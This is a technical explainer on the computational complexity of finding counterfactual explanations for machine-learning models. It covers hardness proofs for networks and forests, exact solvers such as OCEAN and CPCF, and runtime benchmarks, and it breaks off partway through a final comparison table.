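A logic puzzle called 3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. It has n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x₁ is no, or x₂ is yes, or x₃ is no", and at least one of them must hold. The goal is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. It is easy to check a proposed solution by going through the list, but there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a solution when one exists.

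Researchers compare how hard problems are by translating one into another. If a program could quickly rewrite any 3-SAT puzzle as a question about counterfactuals with the same answer, a fast algorithm for counterfactuals would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. A problem is NP-hard if such a translation exists from every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a translation from 3-SAT is enough to prove that another problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

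### The minimum change for diagrams, perceptrons and networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) apply this theory to counterfactuals in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They study models with only yes-or-no features and ask whether changing at most k features can change the model's decision, a question they call "minimum change required". Asking it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes gives the distance to the closest counterfactual. With yes-or-no features, the number of changes is also the L1 distance, so sparsity and proximity are the same measure.

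The question is in NP for any model that runs quickly, because a proposed altered application can be checked quickly by running the model on it. Whether the question is also in P depends on the model.

Finding the smallest number of feature changes that gives the desired class is in P for decision trees, and more generally for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may rejoin. The algorithm starts at the leaves, giving each leaf 0 if it holds the desired class and infinity if it does not. Each test then gets the smaller of the number on the branch the applicant already follows and the number on the other branch plus 1 for the change. The number at the top is the fewest changes the applicant needs. The algorithm visits each test once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram. The method relies on no path testing the same feature twice,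 which is what "free" means. Trees on numerical features often test income several times on one path, and the boxes in the leaf-checking algorithm handle those repeated tests.

The question is also in P for a perceptron, a network without hidden layers that approves when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. The program ranks the features by how far changing each one would move the sum in the desired direction, then changes the top k. If those changes do not flip the decision, no other k changes will.

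Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers and ReLU units. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, a single unit can compute "not x" as ReLU(1 − x) and "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1). Combining these gives "or", so a network can reproduce any logical formula with a modest increase in size.

Their proof then translates vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. An example of vertex cover is deciding whether k lamps, placed at junctions, can light every street in a town when each lamp lights all the streets that meet at its junction. The network has one feature per junction, which records whether it has a lamp, and approves a town only if every street has a lamp on at least one end. For a town with no lamps, the closest counterfactual is the smallest set of lamps that lights every street.

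In this construction it is easy to find some counterfactual, since a lamp at every junction lights every street. Finding the smallest counterfactual is hard, but finding one at most twice that size is easy. This can be done by repeatedly picking a dark street and putting lamps at both ends until no street is dark.

Depth also affects how hard the question is, though more subtly. The question is already NP-complete for networks with only a few layers, so Barceló and colleagues compare shallow and deep networks using parameterized complexity, a finer theory that treats some quantity, here the number of changes, as small. Under the theory's standard assumptions, and with limited weight precision, they show that the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

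The advantage of trees is specific to counterfactuals. Another kind of explanation is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the current decision, whatever values the other features take. Finding that set is NP-complete even for one decision tree, but in P for a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues use computing time as a formal stand-in for interpretability and do not claim it captures what people find understandable.

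### Forests and the number of trees

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* that finding the smallest change that reaches a desired class is NP-hard for additive tree models, which include random forests and boosted trees.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers has a short proof. Lu, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models*, start from a puzzle with K conditions, such as "x₁ is yes and x₂ is no". The puzzle is whether at least m of the conditions can hold at once. They build one tree for each condition, which outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. An input for which the forest's average output is at least m/K is then a solution to the puzzle. The proof sets the cost of every change to zero, so the difficulty lies entirely in reaching the desired class. (The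 paper's own definition requires positive costs, but the slip does no harm, because adding costs cannot make the class easier to reach.)

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines which property of a forest makes the problem hard. The minimum-change question remains NP-complete for forests even when the size of each tree is capped at a fixed limit, as long as the number of trees can grow.

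Limiting the number of trees helps. With k trees of m leaves each, a program can check every combination of one leaf from each tree, so the running time grows roughly as m^k. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues also report that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of trees. This is strong evidence, of the same kind as NP-hardness, that no algorithm can remove k from the exponent.

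They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. Five trees with 64 leaves each and forty trees with 8 leaves each both have 320 leaves in total, but the five deep trees have about a billion combinations of leaves, while the forty shallow ones have about 10³⁶. Many combinations are empty in practice, but the gap shows why a forest's total number of leaves is a poor guide to how hard it is to search.

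Linear models behave differently, because the question is easy for one perceptron but NP-complete for a vote between just two. Suppose each "yes" adds a fixed amount to a total. One model approves totals of at least 100, and the other approves totals of at most 100. If both must approve, the applicant needs a set of features that adds up to exactly 100. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, an NP-complete problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

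This example also shows that the difficulty can depend heavily on the features being yes or no. If each feature could take any value between 0 and 1 and the distance were L1, the two conditions would form a linear program, and the closest counterfactual would be easy to compute. Bassan and colleagues write that their findings extend to real-valued inputs, but they measure change by the number of features that differ, not L1 distance.

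Finding counterfactual explanations for a voting ensemble of neural networks is in the same complexity class as finding them for a single network, because a program can merge the ensemble into one larger network in polynomial time.

### How to hide a logic puzzle in a forest or a network

The translation from 3-SAT is simple enough to do by hand. Artelt and colleagues illustrate theirs with the clause "x₁ is no, or x₂ is yes, or x₃ is no", which is false only when x₁ is yes, x₂ is no and x₃ is yes. A tree with three tests can detect this combination and output a penalty at one of its four leaves and 0 at the other three.

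We can build such a tree for every clause and average their outputs. The average is 0 only if the application breaks no clause. Suppose the bank approves an application exactly when the average is 0. Any approved application is then a solution to the puzzle, and if the puzzle has no solution, no counterfactual exists. Each tree blocks only one-eighth of all possible applications. Whether a few hundred trees together leave any application unblocked depends on how those eighths overlap, and no known algorithm can always work this out quickly.

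A network can do the same with one hidden unit per clause. For the clause above, the unit computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

which is 1 when x₁ and x₃ are yes and x₂ is no, and 0 for every other combination of yes and no. The network's output is the sum of these units, so one hidden layer is enough.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) uses clause units of this kind to prove that reachability is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, including when inputs are continuous. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any input that meets given conditions leads to an output that meets given conditions. Searching for a counterfactual within a certain distance is a problem of this type. With continuous inputs, setting every variable to one half would satisfy all the clause units, so the proof adds two units per variable to penalise values between 0 and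 1.

An earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), repairs flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete and identifies the number of ReLU units as the source of the difficulty. A network with 10 units has at most 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units, and a computer can solve one linear program for each. The number of units in a network affects the difficulty in much the same way as the number of trees in a forest.

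Counterfactuals can be hard to find even when a model is easy to read. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove that finding one is NP-hard for a single decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules with a default decision, even if all the rules are short. For example, if a bank publishes rules of the form "refuse if x₁ is yes, x₂ is no and x₃ is yes" and approves everyone else, anybody can check an application against them, but finding an application that no rule refuses is exactly 3-SAT. A decision tree is easy to search because it divides the inputs into separate regions with a leaf for each, not because it is readable. The rules in a decision set can overlap.

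### The results by type of model

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for many types of model. The main results for finding a single counterfactual, without extra requirements such as plausibility, are below.

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Decision tree or free decision diagram | Polynomial |
| Perceptron | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
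| Graph neural network | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-complete for yes-or-no features |
| Random forest or boosted trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of ReLU networks | NP-complete |

In this table, counterfactual explanations are easy to find for a single decision tree but hard in the worst case for both random forests and ReLU networks. Forests therefore do not fall between trees and networks, as one might expect from calling trees white boxes, forests grey boxes and networks black boxes.

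In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. The street-lamp network is monotonic, because adding a lamp never darkens a lit street, but finding its smallest counterfactual is NP-hard. The polynomial entry for monotonic classifiers must therefore refer to an easier goal, finding a counterfactual in which every change is needed. Such a counterfactual is often good enough for an applicant, but it may not be the closest one.

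The distance measure can also determine how hard the search is. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common class among the known examples most similar to it. When its features are continuous, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete under the L1 distance but takes polynomial time under L2.

Adding a plausibility requirement can remove the advantage of simple models. Artelt and colleagues list finding a counterfactual as NP-complete for perceptrons and decision diagrams when a ReLU network is used to check whether a candidate is realistic. The same must hold for trees. If a tree has a single test, changing one feature is enough to pass it, but the search must still find an input that the network accepts, which is hard however simple the tree is.

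### Why even a loose approximation can be hard

Many applicants would be happy with a counterfactual that is close but not the closest, so it matters whether approximate answers are easier to find. Artelt and colleagues study this for the penalised form of the problem from Wachter and colleagues:

minimise (h(x′) − y′)² + λ·d(x, x′)

Here h(x′) is the model's numerical output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and λ sets the weight of the distance. The objective penalizes a candidate that misses this target but does not rule it out.

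They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible total, where n is the size of the model and p can be any polynomial. The theorems cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

The proof uses the 3-SAT construction with a very large penalty for breaking a clause. Suppose the puzzle has 100 variables, each changed variable adds 1 to the total, λ is 1, and an algorithm is guaranteed to return a total within a factor of one million of the best. Let the target be 0, and let the model output 0 for a solution and at least 10,001 for anything else. If the puzzle has a solution, the best total is at most 100, even if every variable has to change, so the algorithm must return a total of at most 100 million. Any candidate that breaks a clause has a total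 above 100 million, because 10,001 squared is 100,020,001, so the algorithm must return a solution to the puzzle. For a larger factor, the proof uses a larger penalty.

The theorem rules out a fast method that always finds a valid counterfactual when one exists. The huge factor comes from the penalty for missing the target. With 100 yes-or-no features, any two inputs differ in at most 100 places, so every valid counterfactual is at most 100 times as far away as the closest one, not millions of times.

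Distance itself is also hard to approximate for networks, but the known factor is much smaller than the exponential one. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues for ReLU networks and the L1 distance. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of units. For a thousand units, ln n is about 7, and a counterfactual seven times too far away would still be poor advice.

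### How far the worst case matters in practice

These proofs concern the worst case: if P and NP differ, no fast exact method works for every forest or network. The hard examples are models that researchers built to encode a puzzle. A forest that a bank trains on its customers' data may be much easier. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic searches often give useful counterfactuals and call for more research on average cases. Practical solvers can find exact counterfactuals for many trained forests and networks.

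Most of the theorems assume yes-or-no features, and Artelt and colleagues describe the continuous case as largely unexplored. The hardness result for forests still carries over to continuous features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, every threshold is 0.5 and the applicant starts at 0 on every feature, then each change from "no" to "yes" becomes a move of 0.5, and the closest counterfactual is as hard to find as before. For networks, the reachability results already cover continuous inputs.

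The number of features also affects how hard the search is. A forest with two features and 100 thresholds on each has only 10,201 cells in its grid, however many trees it contains, and a program can check them all. For networks, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* leaves open whether the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed.

Short counterfactuals are another exception, and perhaps the most useful one. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that if all features are yes or no, a program can try every set of at most k changes. With n features, this takes on the order of n^k runs of the model, which is polynomial for any fixed k. With 30 features and at most three changes, there are 4,525 sets to try, whether the model is a tree, a forest or a network. NP-hardness is no obstacle at this scale if the explanation is meant for a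 person who will not read more than three changes. The number of runs grows quickly with longer explanations, and they prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in k even for forests of very small trees.

Complexity theory also measures running time relative to the size of the model. Searching a tree is fast relative to its number of leaves, but the tree may be enormous. For example, rewriting a forest as one equivalent tree can make it exponentially larger. Searching that tree would take time proportional to its size, so the difficulty would now come from the size of the tree.

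Finally, a bank usually has at least one approved application. If the model approves one known customer, that customer's record is a valid counterfactual for everyone the bank refused. In the 3-SAT forest, such a record would be a solution to the puzzle. Having one removes the difficulty behind the exponential approximation result, but finding the closest counterfactual is still hard. A program can also start from the known record and restore the applicant's original values one at a time for as long as the model still approves.

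Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that known records were often much farther away than the closest counterfactual. For their oblique breast cancer tree, the nearest record that the tree assigned to the desired class was an average L2 distance of 0.86 away, while the closest counterfactual was 0.35 away. The gap was much larger on the digit images, at 53.5 against 0.63. When some features must stay fixed, a usable record also has to match the input on all of them. With 22% of the breast cancer features fixed, only 17% of inputs had a usable record. On a credit dataset, fixing 7% of the features left no usable record for any input, although the leaf-by-leaf search still found a counterfactual for every one.

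## Exact and approximate search in random forests and boosted trees

Checking one leaf at a time finds the closest counterfactual in a single tree. In a forest the trees vote, so a change to the input that changes one tree's prediction may not change the forest's, and two changes that fail separately may work together.

### A vote of three trees

Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a forest of three trees and approves an application if at least two of them do. The first is the tree from the earlier loan example, which approves applicants with incomes above £40,000 or debts of at most £8,000. The second approves those with incomes above £34,000, and the third approves those with debts of at most £13,000. The applicant still has an income of £30,000 and debts of £16,000, so all three trees refuse.

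Two income thresholds and two debt thresholds divide the possible applications into nine cells. For each cell, the table gives the number of trees that approve and, where they form a majority, the L1 distance from the applicant in thousands of pounds.

| | Debts up to 8 | Debts from 8 to 13 | Debts above 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 34 | 2 votes, distance 8 | 1 vote | 0 votes (the applicant) |
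| Income from 34 to 40 | 3 votes, distance 12 | 2 votes, distance 7 | 1 vote |
| Income above 40 | 3 votes, distance 18 | 3 votes, distance 13 | 2 votes, distance 10 |

The closest counterfactual is in the middle cell, where the applicant raises her income by 4 and cuts her debts by 3, a total change of 7. The second and third trees then vote for approval, while the first still votes against it. Changing only her debts would require a cut of 8, and changing only her income would require an increase of 10. Raising income by 4 or cutting debts by 3 alone wins only one vote, so a search has to consider the trees jointly.

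Nine cells are easy to check, but each new threshold splits every cell it crosses, so larger forests soon have too many cells to check one by one. One more income threshold would add three cells to the table above, while one more threshold in a grid of ten features with ten intervals each would add a billion.

### Turning the forest into constraints

Exact solvers describe the forest with constraints that every counterfactual must satisfy, and search the combinations of leaves that satisfy them instead of listing the cells. Let z(t, ℓ) be 1 if the counterfactual lands in leaf ℓ of tree t, and 0 otherwise.

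1. Each tree has exactly one chosen leaf, so Σ z(t, ℓ) = 1 over the leaves of every tree t.
2. The features must agree with the chosen leaves. If z(t, ℓ) = 1, every feature must lie within the limits of leaf ℓ.
3. The desired class must win. Leaf ℓ of tree t gives class y a score p(t, ℓ, y), and tree t has weight w(t). The total Σ w(t) · p(t, ℓ, y) · z(t, ℓ) over all trees and leaves must be higher for the desired class than for any other, by a small margin.
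4. Among all the inputs that satisfy these rules, the solver minimises the distance d(x, x′).

For a majority vote, p is 1 for the class the leaf votes for and 0 for the others. The same rules apply to boosted trees, except that p can be any number. In the loan example, the best choice is the refusing leaf of the first tree and the approving leaves of the other two. Together these leaves limit income to between 34 and 40 and debts to between 8 and 13. The nearest point within those limits is 7 away.

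A solver rarely needs to try every choice of leaves. It fixes some of the leaves and calculates a lower bound on the distance to any counterfactual that uses them. Once it has found a counterfactual at distance 8, it can discard every partial choice whose bound is 8 or more, which may remove millions of cells in one step. When no choices remain, the best counterfactual found is the closest one. The problem is NP-hard, so some forests will take any such solver too long, but on ordinary forests the way the rules are written greatly affects the solving time.

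### OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF

In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) wrote the rules as a mixed-integer program and called the method OCEAN. A mixed-integer solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values such as 0.4, which turns the problem into a linear program that is easy to solve. The resulting distance is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then fixes one of the variables at 0 or 1 and repeats the calculation. The approach works best with few yes-or-no variables.

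Earlier programs, by Cui and colleagues and then by Kanamori and colleagues, used such a variable for every leaf and for every interval of every feature. OCEAN needs only one for each level of each tree, to record whether the path turns left or right there. A tree of depth 5 has 5 of these variables instead of up to 32. The other variables track one unit of flow that enters at the top of the tree. The left-or-right variable at each level blocks the flow to one side, so the whole unit ends up in a single leaf. The saving grows with depth. For 100 trees of depth 8 on Adult, the constraints of the earlier program had 3.2 million non-zero terms and OCEAN's had about 128,000.

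Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with the earlier program on eight datasets, using 100 trees of depth 5. OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per counterfactual on average. The earlier program was slightly faster on COMPAS, which has only five features, but it exceeded the 900-second limit on Online News and Spambase, which have dozens of numerical features.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen (2025) translated the problem into MaxSAT, a form made up entirely of true-or-false statements. Hard statements must hold, while breaking a soft statement incurs a penalty, and the solver looks for the lowest total penalty. In their method, hard statements encode the structure of the trees and the winning vote, and soft statements encode the distance. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

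The loan applicant would have four soft statements: income stays at or below 34 (penalty 4), income stays at or below 40 (penalty 6), debts stay above 13 (penalty 3) and debts stay above 8 (penalty 5). Moving to the middle cell breaks the statements about 34 and 13, for a total penalty of 7. Cutting debts to 8 breaks both debt statements, for a total penalty of 8. The total penalty always equals the L1 distance.

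CPCF, the method from Khouna and colleagues, uses constraint programming, which gives each variable a list of possible values and keeps deleting those that cannot be part of a solution. CPCF has one variable per numerical feature, which records only the interval the feature falls in. This loses nothing, because the forest treats all values in an interval alike. A table then gives the penalty for moving to each interval. For the applicant's income the penalties are 0, 4 and 10, and for her debts 8, 3 and 0.

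Suppose the solver has found that cutting debts to 8 works and now searches for a total change below 8. It can immediately rule out incomes above 40, which require a change of 10, and debts of 8 or less, which require a change of 8. The first tree then has no approving leaf left, so the other two trees must both approve. This requires income above 34 and debts of at most 13, so the solver reaches the middle cell without trying any alternatives. Searching next for a total below 7 leads to a contradiction, because getting both trees to approve requires a change of 4 + 3. This proves that 7 is the minimum.

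Interval costs also make it easy to change the distance measure, because only the numbers in the table change. For the L2 distance, OCEAN has to solve a quadratic program, and CPCF's lead over it was especially large on datasets with many numerical features. Both methods can stop early and still limit how far the best counterfactual found so far can be from optimal. If its distance is 8 and the lower bound is 6, it is at most 2 further away than necessary.

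### Majority votes and averaged votes

The random forests described so far use hard voting, in which each tree casts one vote. Many software packages instead use soft voting. Each leaf stores the share of its training records in each class, and the forest averages the shares from the leaves that an application reaches. The two rules can disagree. If three leaves have approval shares of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, hard voting approves the application by two votes to one, but soft voting refuses it because the average share is 0.40. A search that assumes the wrong rule can therefore return a counterfactual that the bank's model rejects.

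The voting rule matters most for MaxSAT. Under hard voting the solver only has to count trees, which true-or-false statements express compactly, but under soft voting it has to compare sums of fractions. Khouna and colleagues extended the method to soft voting by multiplying the differences between class scores by a billion, rounding them to whole numbers and translating the resulting inequality into true-or-false statements. The translation is exact enough for practical purposes but very large. MaxSAT was the fastest method on hard-voting forests but was no longer efficient on soft-voting forests made of the same trees. The software now lets users switch on majority voting and otherwise compares averaged shares, according to OCEAN's documentation page *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*.

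Knowing that a model is a random forest is not enough to predict which exact method is best or how long the search will take. A user might never notice a change in how the forest combines its leaves' outputs, but that change can reverse the ranking of the methods.

### How long exact searches take

Khouna and colleagues compared the methods on ten datasets and three kinds of model: hard-voting forests, soft-voting forests and boosted trees trained with XGBoost. The standard model had 100 trees of depth 5. They trained each model with five random seeds and searched for counterfactuals for 50 records each time, allowing up to 900 seconds per search. For all three kinds of model, CPCF and OCEAN both proved that their counterfactual was the closest for more than 99% of the records. MACE, an older exact method, was much slower.

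The table gives the median time in seconds for soft-voting forests, including the time to set up the constraints. The last two columns are for searches that also require the counterfactual to be plausible, a requirement explained in the next part.

| Dataset | CPCF | OCEAN | CPCF, plausible | OCEAN, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students Performance | 1.43 | 5.82 | 9.51 | 25.81 |
| Seeds | 1.62 | 20.19 | 18.50 | 78.45 |
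| Breast Cancer (9 features) | 1.87 | 7.16 | 16.51 | 38.02 |
| COMPAS | 2.02 | 11.96 | 17.78 | 48.41 |
| Phishing | 2.07 | 6.84 | 9.29 | 28.03 |
| Credit Card | 3.06 | 15.74 | 12.85 | 39.86 |
| German Credit | 3.36 | 13.92 | 12.23 | 50.73 |
| Adult | 4.62 | 10.31 | 10.92 | 27.00 |
| Online News | 6.28 | 41.88 | 21.60 | 132.48 |
| Spambase | 11.58 | 61.92 | 43.44 | 106.68 |

CPCF was between 2 and 12 times as fast as OCEAN, but much of the gap comes from setting up the constraints. After that, the two solvers took very similar times. A bank that sets up the constraints once and reuses them for thousands of applicants would gain much less from switching to CPCF. The two methods also ran on different solvers, OCEAN on the commercial solver Gurobi and CPCF on Google's CP-SAT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formulation.

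OCEAN's times here are far longer than those from 2021, although the forests have the same nominal size. They rose from 1.2 to 10.3 seconds on Adult and from 2.7 to 61.9 seconds on Spambase. The newer figures include set-up time, which earlier studies usually left out, and Khouna and colleagues set Gurobi to a stricter numerical precision. The computers and the cases explained were also different. Times from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing a forest with a network.

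Larger forests take longer to search. Parmentier and Vidal varied the number of trees and their depth separately. OCEAN's average times in seconds were as follows:

| Forest | Adult | German Credit | Online News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trees of depth 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 100 trees of depth 5 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 2.97 |
| 500 trees of depth 5 | 22.96 | 13.82 | 47.35 |
| 100 trees of depth 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
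| 100 trees of depth 8 | 12.35 | 5.11 | 72.87 |

With 50 times as many trees, the search took roughly 300 to 700 times as long. The number of leaf combinations grows far faster than that, so the solver must be discarding nearly all of them. Increasing the depth from 3 to 8, which raises the maximum number of leaves per tree from 8 to 256, made the search 20 to 330 times as long. In the 2026 comparison, CPCF's times rose more slowly than OCEAN's with both the number and depth of trees for soft-voting forests and boosted trees. For hard-voting forests, MaxSAT was faster over much of the range, though CPCF scaled better with the number of trees.

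Both studies tested trees only up to depth 8, but many forests in use have no depth limit. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran OCEAN on forests of 100 fully grown trees, with a limit of 500 seconds on a single processor core. On breast cancer data, where the trees averaged 52 leaves, it took 2 to 5 seconds. On Spambase, with about 600 leaves per tree, it took 75 seconds for the L2 distance and ran out of time for L1. It also ran out of time on yeast data, with 734 leaves per tree, and on every larger forest they tried. They conclude that claims about the scalability of mixed-integer methods are too optimistic. Parmentier and Vidal used four threads instead of a single core, but a few more threads would not be enough for trees with thousands of leaves. CPCF may do better on such forests, but its published tests don't settle this.

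### Requiring a plausible counterfactual

A forest assigns a class to every possible input, including combinations of values that no real person has. Its decisions are fairly arbitrary in regions with little data. An exact search finds the closest input to the applicant that the forest would approve, so it will return one from such a region if that is where the closest approval lies.

Parmentier and Vidal prevent it with an isolation forest, a standard tool for detecting outliers. Each isolation tree takes a random sample of the data and splits it at random thresholds until every record is on its own. Unusual records take fewer splits to separate than typical ones, so they end up in shallower leaves. The average depth of a record's leaves measures how ordinary it is. The method trains the isolation forest only on records from the desired class and sets the minimum average depth so that about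 10% of them would count as outliers.

This fits neatly into an exact search because the isolation forest also consists of trees. The solver chooses one leaf in each isolation tree, with the same consistency rules as before, and adds a single constraint:

Σ depth(t, ℓ) · z(t, ℓ) ≥ δ · T

Here T is the number of isolation trees, the sum runs over their leaves, and δ is the minimum average depth. CPCF uses the same constraint with a correction for leaves that still hold several training records.

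The extra trees make the search slower. In 2021 the requirement roughly doubled OCEAN's running time. In the 2026 study it made CPCF take between 2.4 and 11 times as long, with the largest increase on Seeds, but CPCF remained faster than OCEAN on every dataset. With the requirement, every counterfactual passed the test. Without it, the share of CPCF's answers that would have passed ranged from 18% on Seeds to 96% on Adult.

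Plausible counterfactuals can also be much further away. When Parmentier and Vidal required plausibility, the average distance rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit Card and from 0.09 to 1.13 on German Credit, with each numerical feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. It did not change on Online News and Spambase, because all the unconstrained answers were already plausible. They deny that this is a trade-off between distance and plausibility, since a misleading target does not help anyone reach a goal and may cause further losses. That argument is persuasive when the nearby counterfactual is an artefact of the model, but weaker when the isolation forest may be wrong to reject it. None of the unconstrained answers on Credit Card were plausible in 2021, but 70% were in 2026, after changes to the depth formula and the records explained. The boundary between an artefact and a merely uncommon applicant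 depends a good deal on how one sets up the isolation forest.

### Rewriting the forest as one tree

All these methods solve a new problem for each applicant. An alternative is to do the hard computation once, by converting the forest into a single tree that makes exactly the same decisions.

A single tree can represent the nine cells of the loan forest with only five leaves. It first approves incomes above 40. For incomes between 34 and 40, it approves debts of at most 13, and for lower incomes it approves debts of at most 8. The three approving boxes are at distances of 10, 7 and 8 from the applicant, and the leaf-by-leaf search for one tree immediately finds the nearest, at distance 7.

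*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) turns this idea into a method for larger forests. The method first extracts a set of labelled boxes that covers the whole input space, using the faster of two exact procedures from *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*. The slower procedure produces the fewest possible boxes, but a somewhat larger number barely slows the later searches. The method then sorts the boxes of each class into a hierarchy of groups and records the outer limits of every group. To explain a decision, the program measures the distance from the applicant to the outer limits of the nearest groups and searches the closest group first. If a group's limits are further away than the closest box found so far, the program skips the whole group, because none of its boxes can be closer.

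The skipping is very effective. For forests of 100 trees with depth 5, the hierarchy for the diabetes data had about 4.5 million groups and boxes, and an average search looked at 711 of them. These are the times for such forests:

| Dataset | Building the map, seconds | One counterfactual from the map, milliseconds | One counterfactual from OCEAN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
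| FICO (credit risk) | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Seeds | 120 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 467 | 32.1 | 43.0 |
| Breast Cancer (9 features) | 557 | 45.2 | 1.1 |

The map is worth building only if enough people need an explanation. It overtakes OCEAN by the eleventh patient on the diabetes data, but only after about 500 patients on the breast cancer data.

The datasets differ so much because of their features. In these versions of COMPAS and FICO, every feature is a category or a yes-or-no value, so even 100 trees can produce only a few distinct thresholds. The COMPAS hierarchy had 280 nodes on average. Diabetes has eight continuous measurements, and each tree can split them at new thresholds. The size of the map can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten thousand between forests with the same number of trees and levels.

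Khouna and colleagues also tested forests of up to 1,000 trees with depth 10. Building the map took 5 minutes on Seeds, 37 minutes on the diabetes data and almost two hours on the breast cancer data. Once the map was built, finding a counterfactual still took less than 40 milliseconds. The method worked on all of these forests, so the experiments don't show at what size it would fail. However, the five datasets have only 6 to 10 features each. The number of boxes can grow exponentially, and the maps for 100 trees already took up gigabytes of memory on three of the datasets. Spambase, with 57 numerical features, would be a much harder test.

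A second version of the method limits the preparation by stopping after a fixed number of boxes. It certifies a region by assuming the worst case for each tree. For example, the first tree may refuse some applications with an income above 34 and debts of at most 13, but the other two trees approve them all, so the method can safely label the whole region as approved. If the worst case is inconclusive, the method splits the region and tries again. Any regions it has not certified when it stops are left unresolved.

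The program can then compare an applicant's distance to the nearest certified approval with the distance to the nearest unresolved region. If the certified approval is at least as close, it must be the closest counterfactual. Otherwise, it is farther away than the closest counterfactual by at most the difference between the two distances. Setting a limit of a million certified boxes cut the preparation time for the largest breast cancer forest from nearly two hours to three minutes, and the program could still certify every answer it gave. With a limit of 10,000 boxes, the program certified none of its answers for the large diabetes forest, and they were on average 1.74 times as far away as the closest counterfactuals.

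Other researchers convert forests into single trees to explain them more generally. In *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025) report a conversion more than ten times as fast as earlier ones of its kind, with trees of similar size. A faster conversion would ease the main bottleneck of counterfactual maps, but a tree with millions of leaves would still be too large for a person to read.

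### Faster searches without proof

Tolomei and colleagues (2017) introduced feature tweaking, the heuristic search that overshot even on single trees. In a forest, it takes one tree at a time, finds small changes that would move the input to a leaf of the desired class, and checks whether they change the whole forest's decision.

In the loan forest, the first tree gives two candidates, cutting debts to 8 or raising income above 40, and the forest accepts both. The second tree gives an income just above 34 and the third gives debts of 13, but the forest rejects both because each wins only one vote. Feature tweaking therefore returns the counterfactual at distance 8 and never tries the combination at distance 7. If the first tree tested only savings, every candidate would win a single vote and the method would return nothing, although the counterfactual at distance 7 would still exist.

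Another approach, FOCUS, by Lucic and colleagues, smooths the trees so that gradients can guide the search. It replaces each test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The second tree's test could become

1 / (1 + e^(−k(income − 34)))

With k = 0.5, the curve rises from 0.12 at an income of 30 to 0.18 at 31, so the search moves toward higher income. With k = 5, the curve almost matches the real test, but it is practically flat at 30 and gives the search no direction. A small k gives a clear direction, but the smoothed model may disagree with the real forest. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write that FOCUS and feature tweaking are both slow on large forests and often fail as features or trees increase, but their main comparison includes only feature tweaking.

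Their own method, LIRE, is the search mentioned earlier that looks only in boxes containing real data. It runs every known record through the forest, notes which leaf the record reaches in each tree, and stores the box where those leaves overlap. To explain a decision, it finds the nearest point in each stored box of the desired class and keeps the closest. The number of boxes cannot exceed the number of records, however many trees the forest has. If no past customer had an income between 34 and 40 together with debts between 8 and 13, LIRE would miss the middle cell of the loan forest.

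Khouna and colleagues used their maps, which give the true minimum distance, to measure how far such methods overshoot it. The methods included EECE (Zhang and Zhong, 2025), which combines candidates from single trees with LIRE's boxes, and DiCE, which uses only the forest's predictions. The table shows the average distance as a multiple of the minimum for 100 trees of depth 5, with the share of searches that found no valid counterfactual in brackets.

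| Dataset | Feature tweaking | LIRE | EECE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.0 (41%) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 (15%) |
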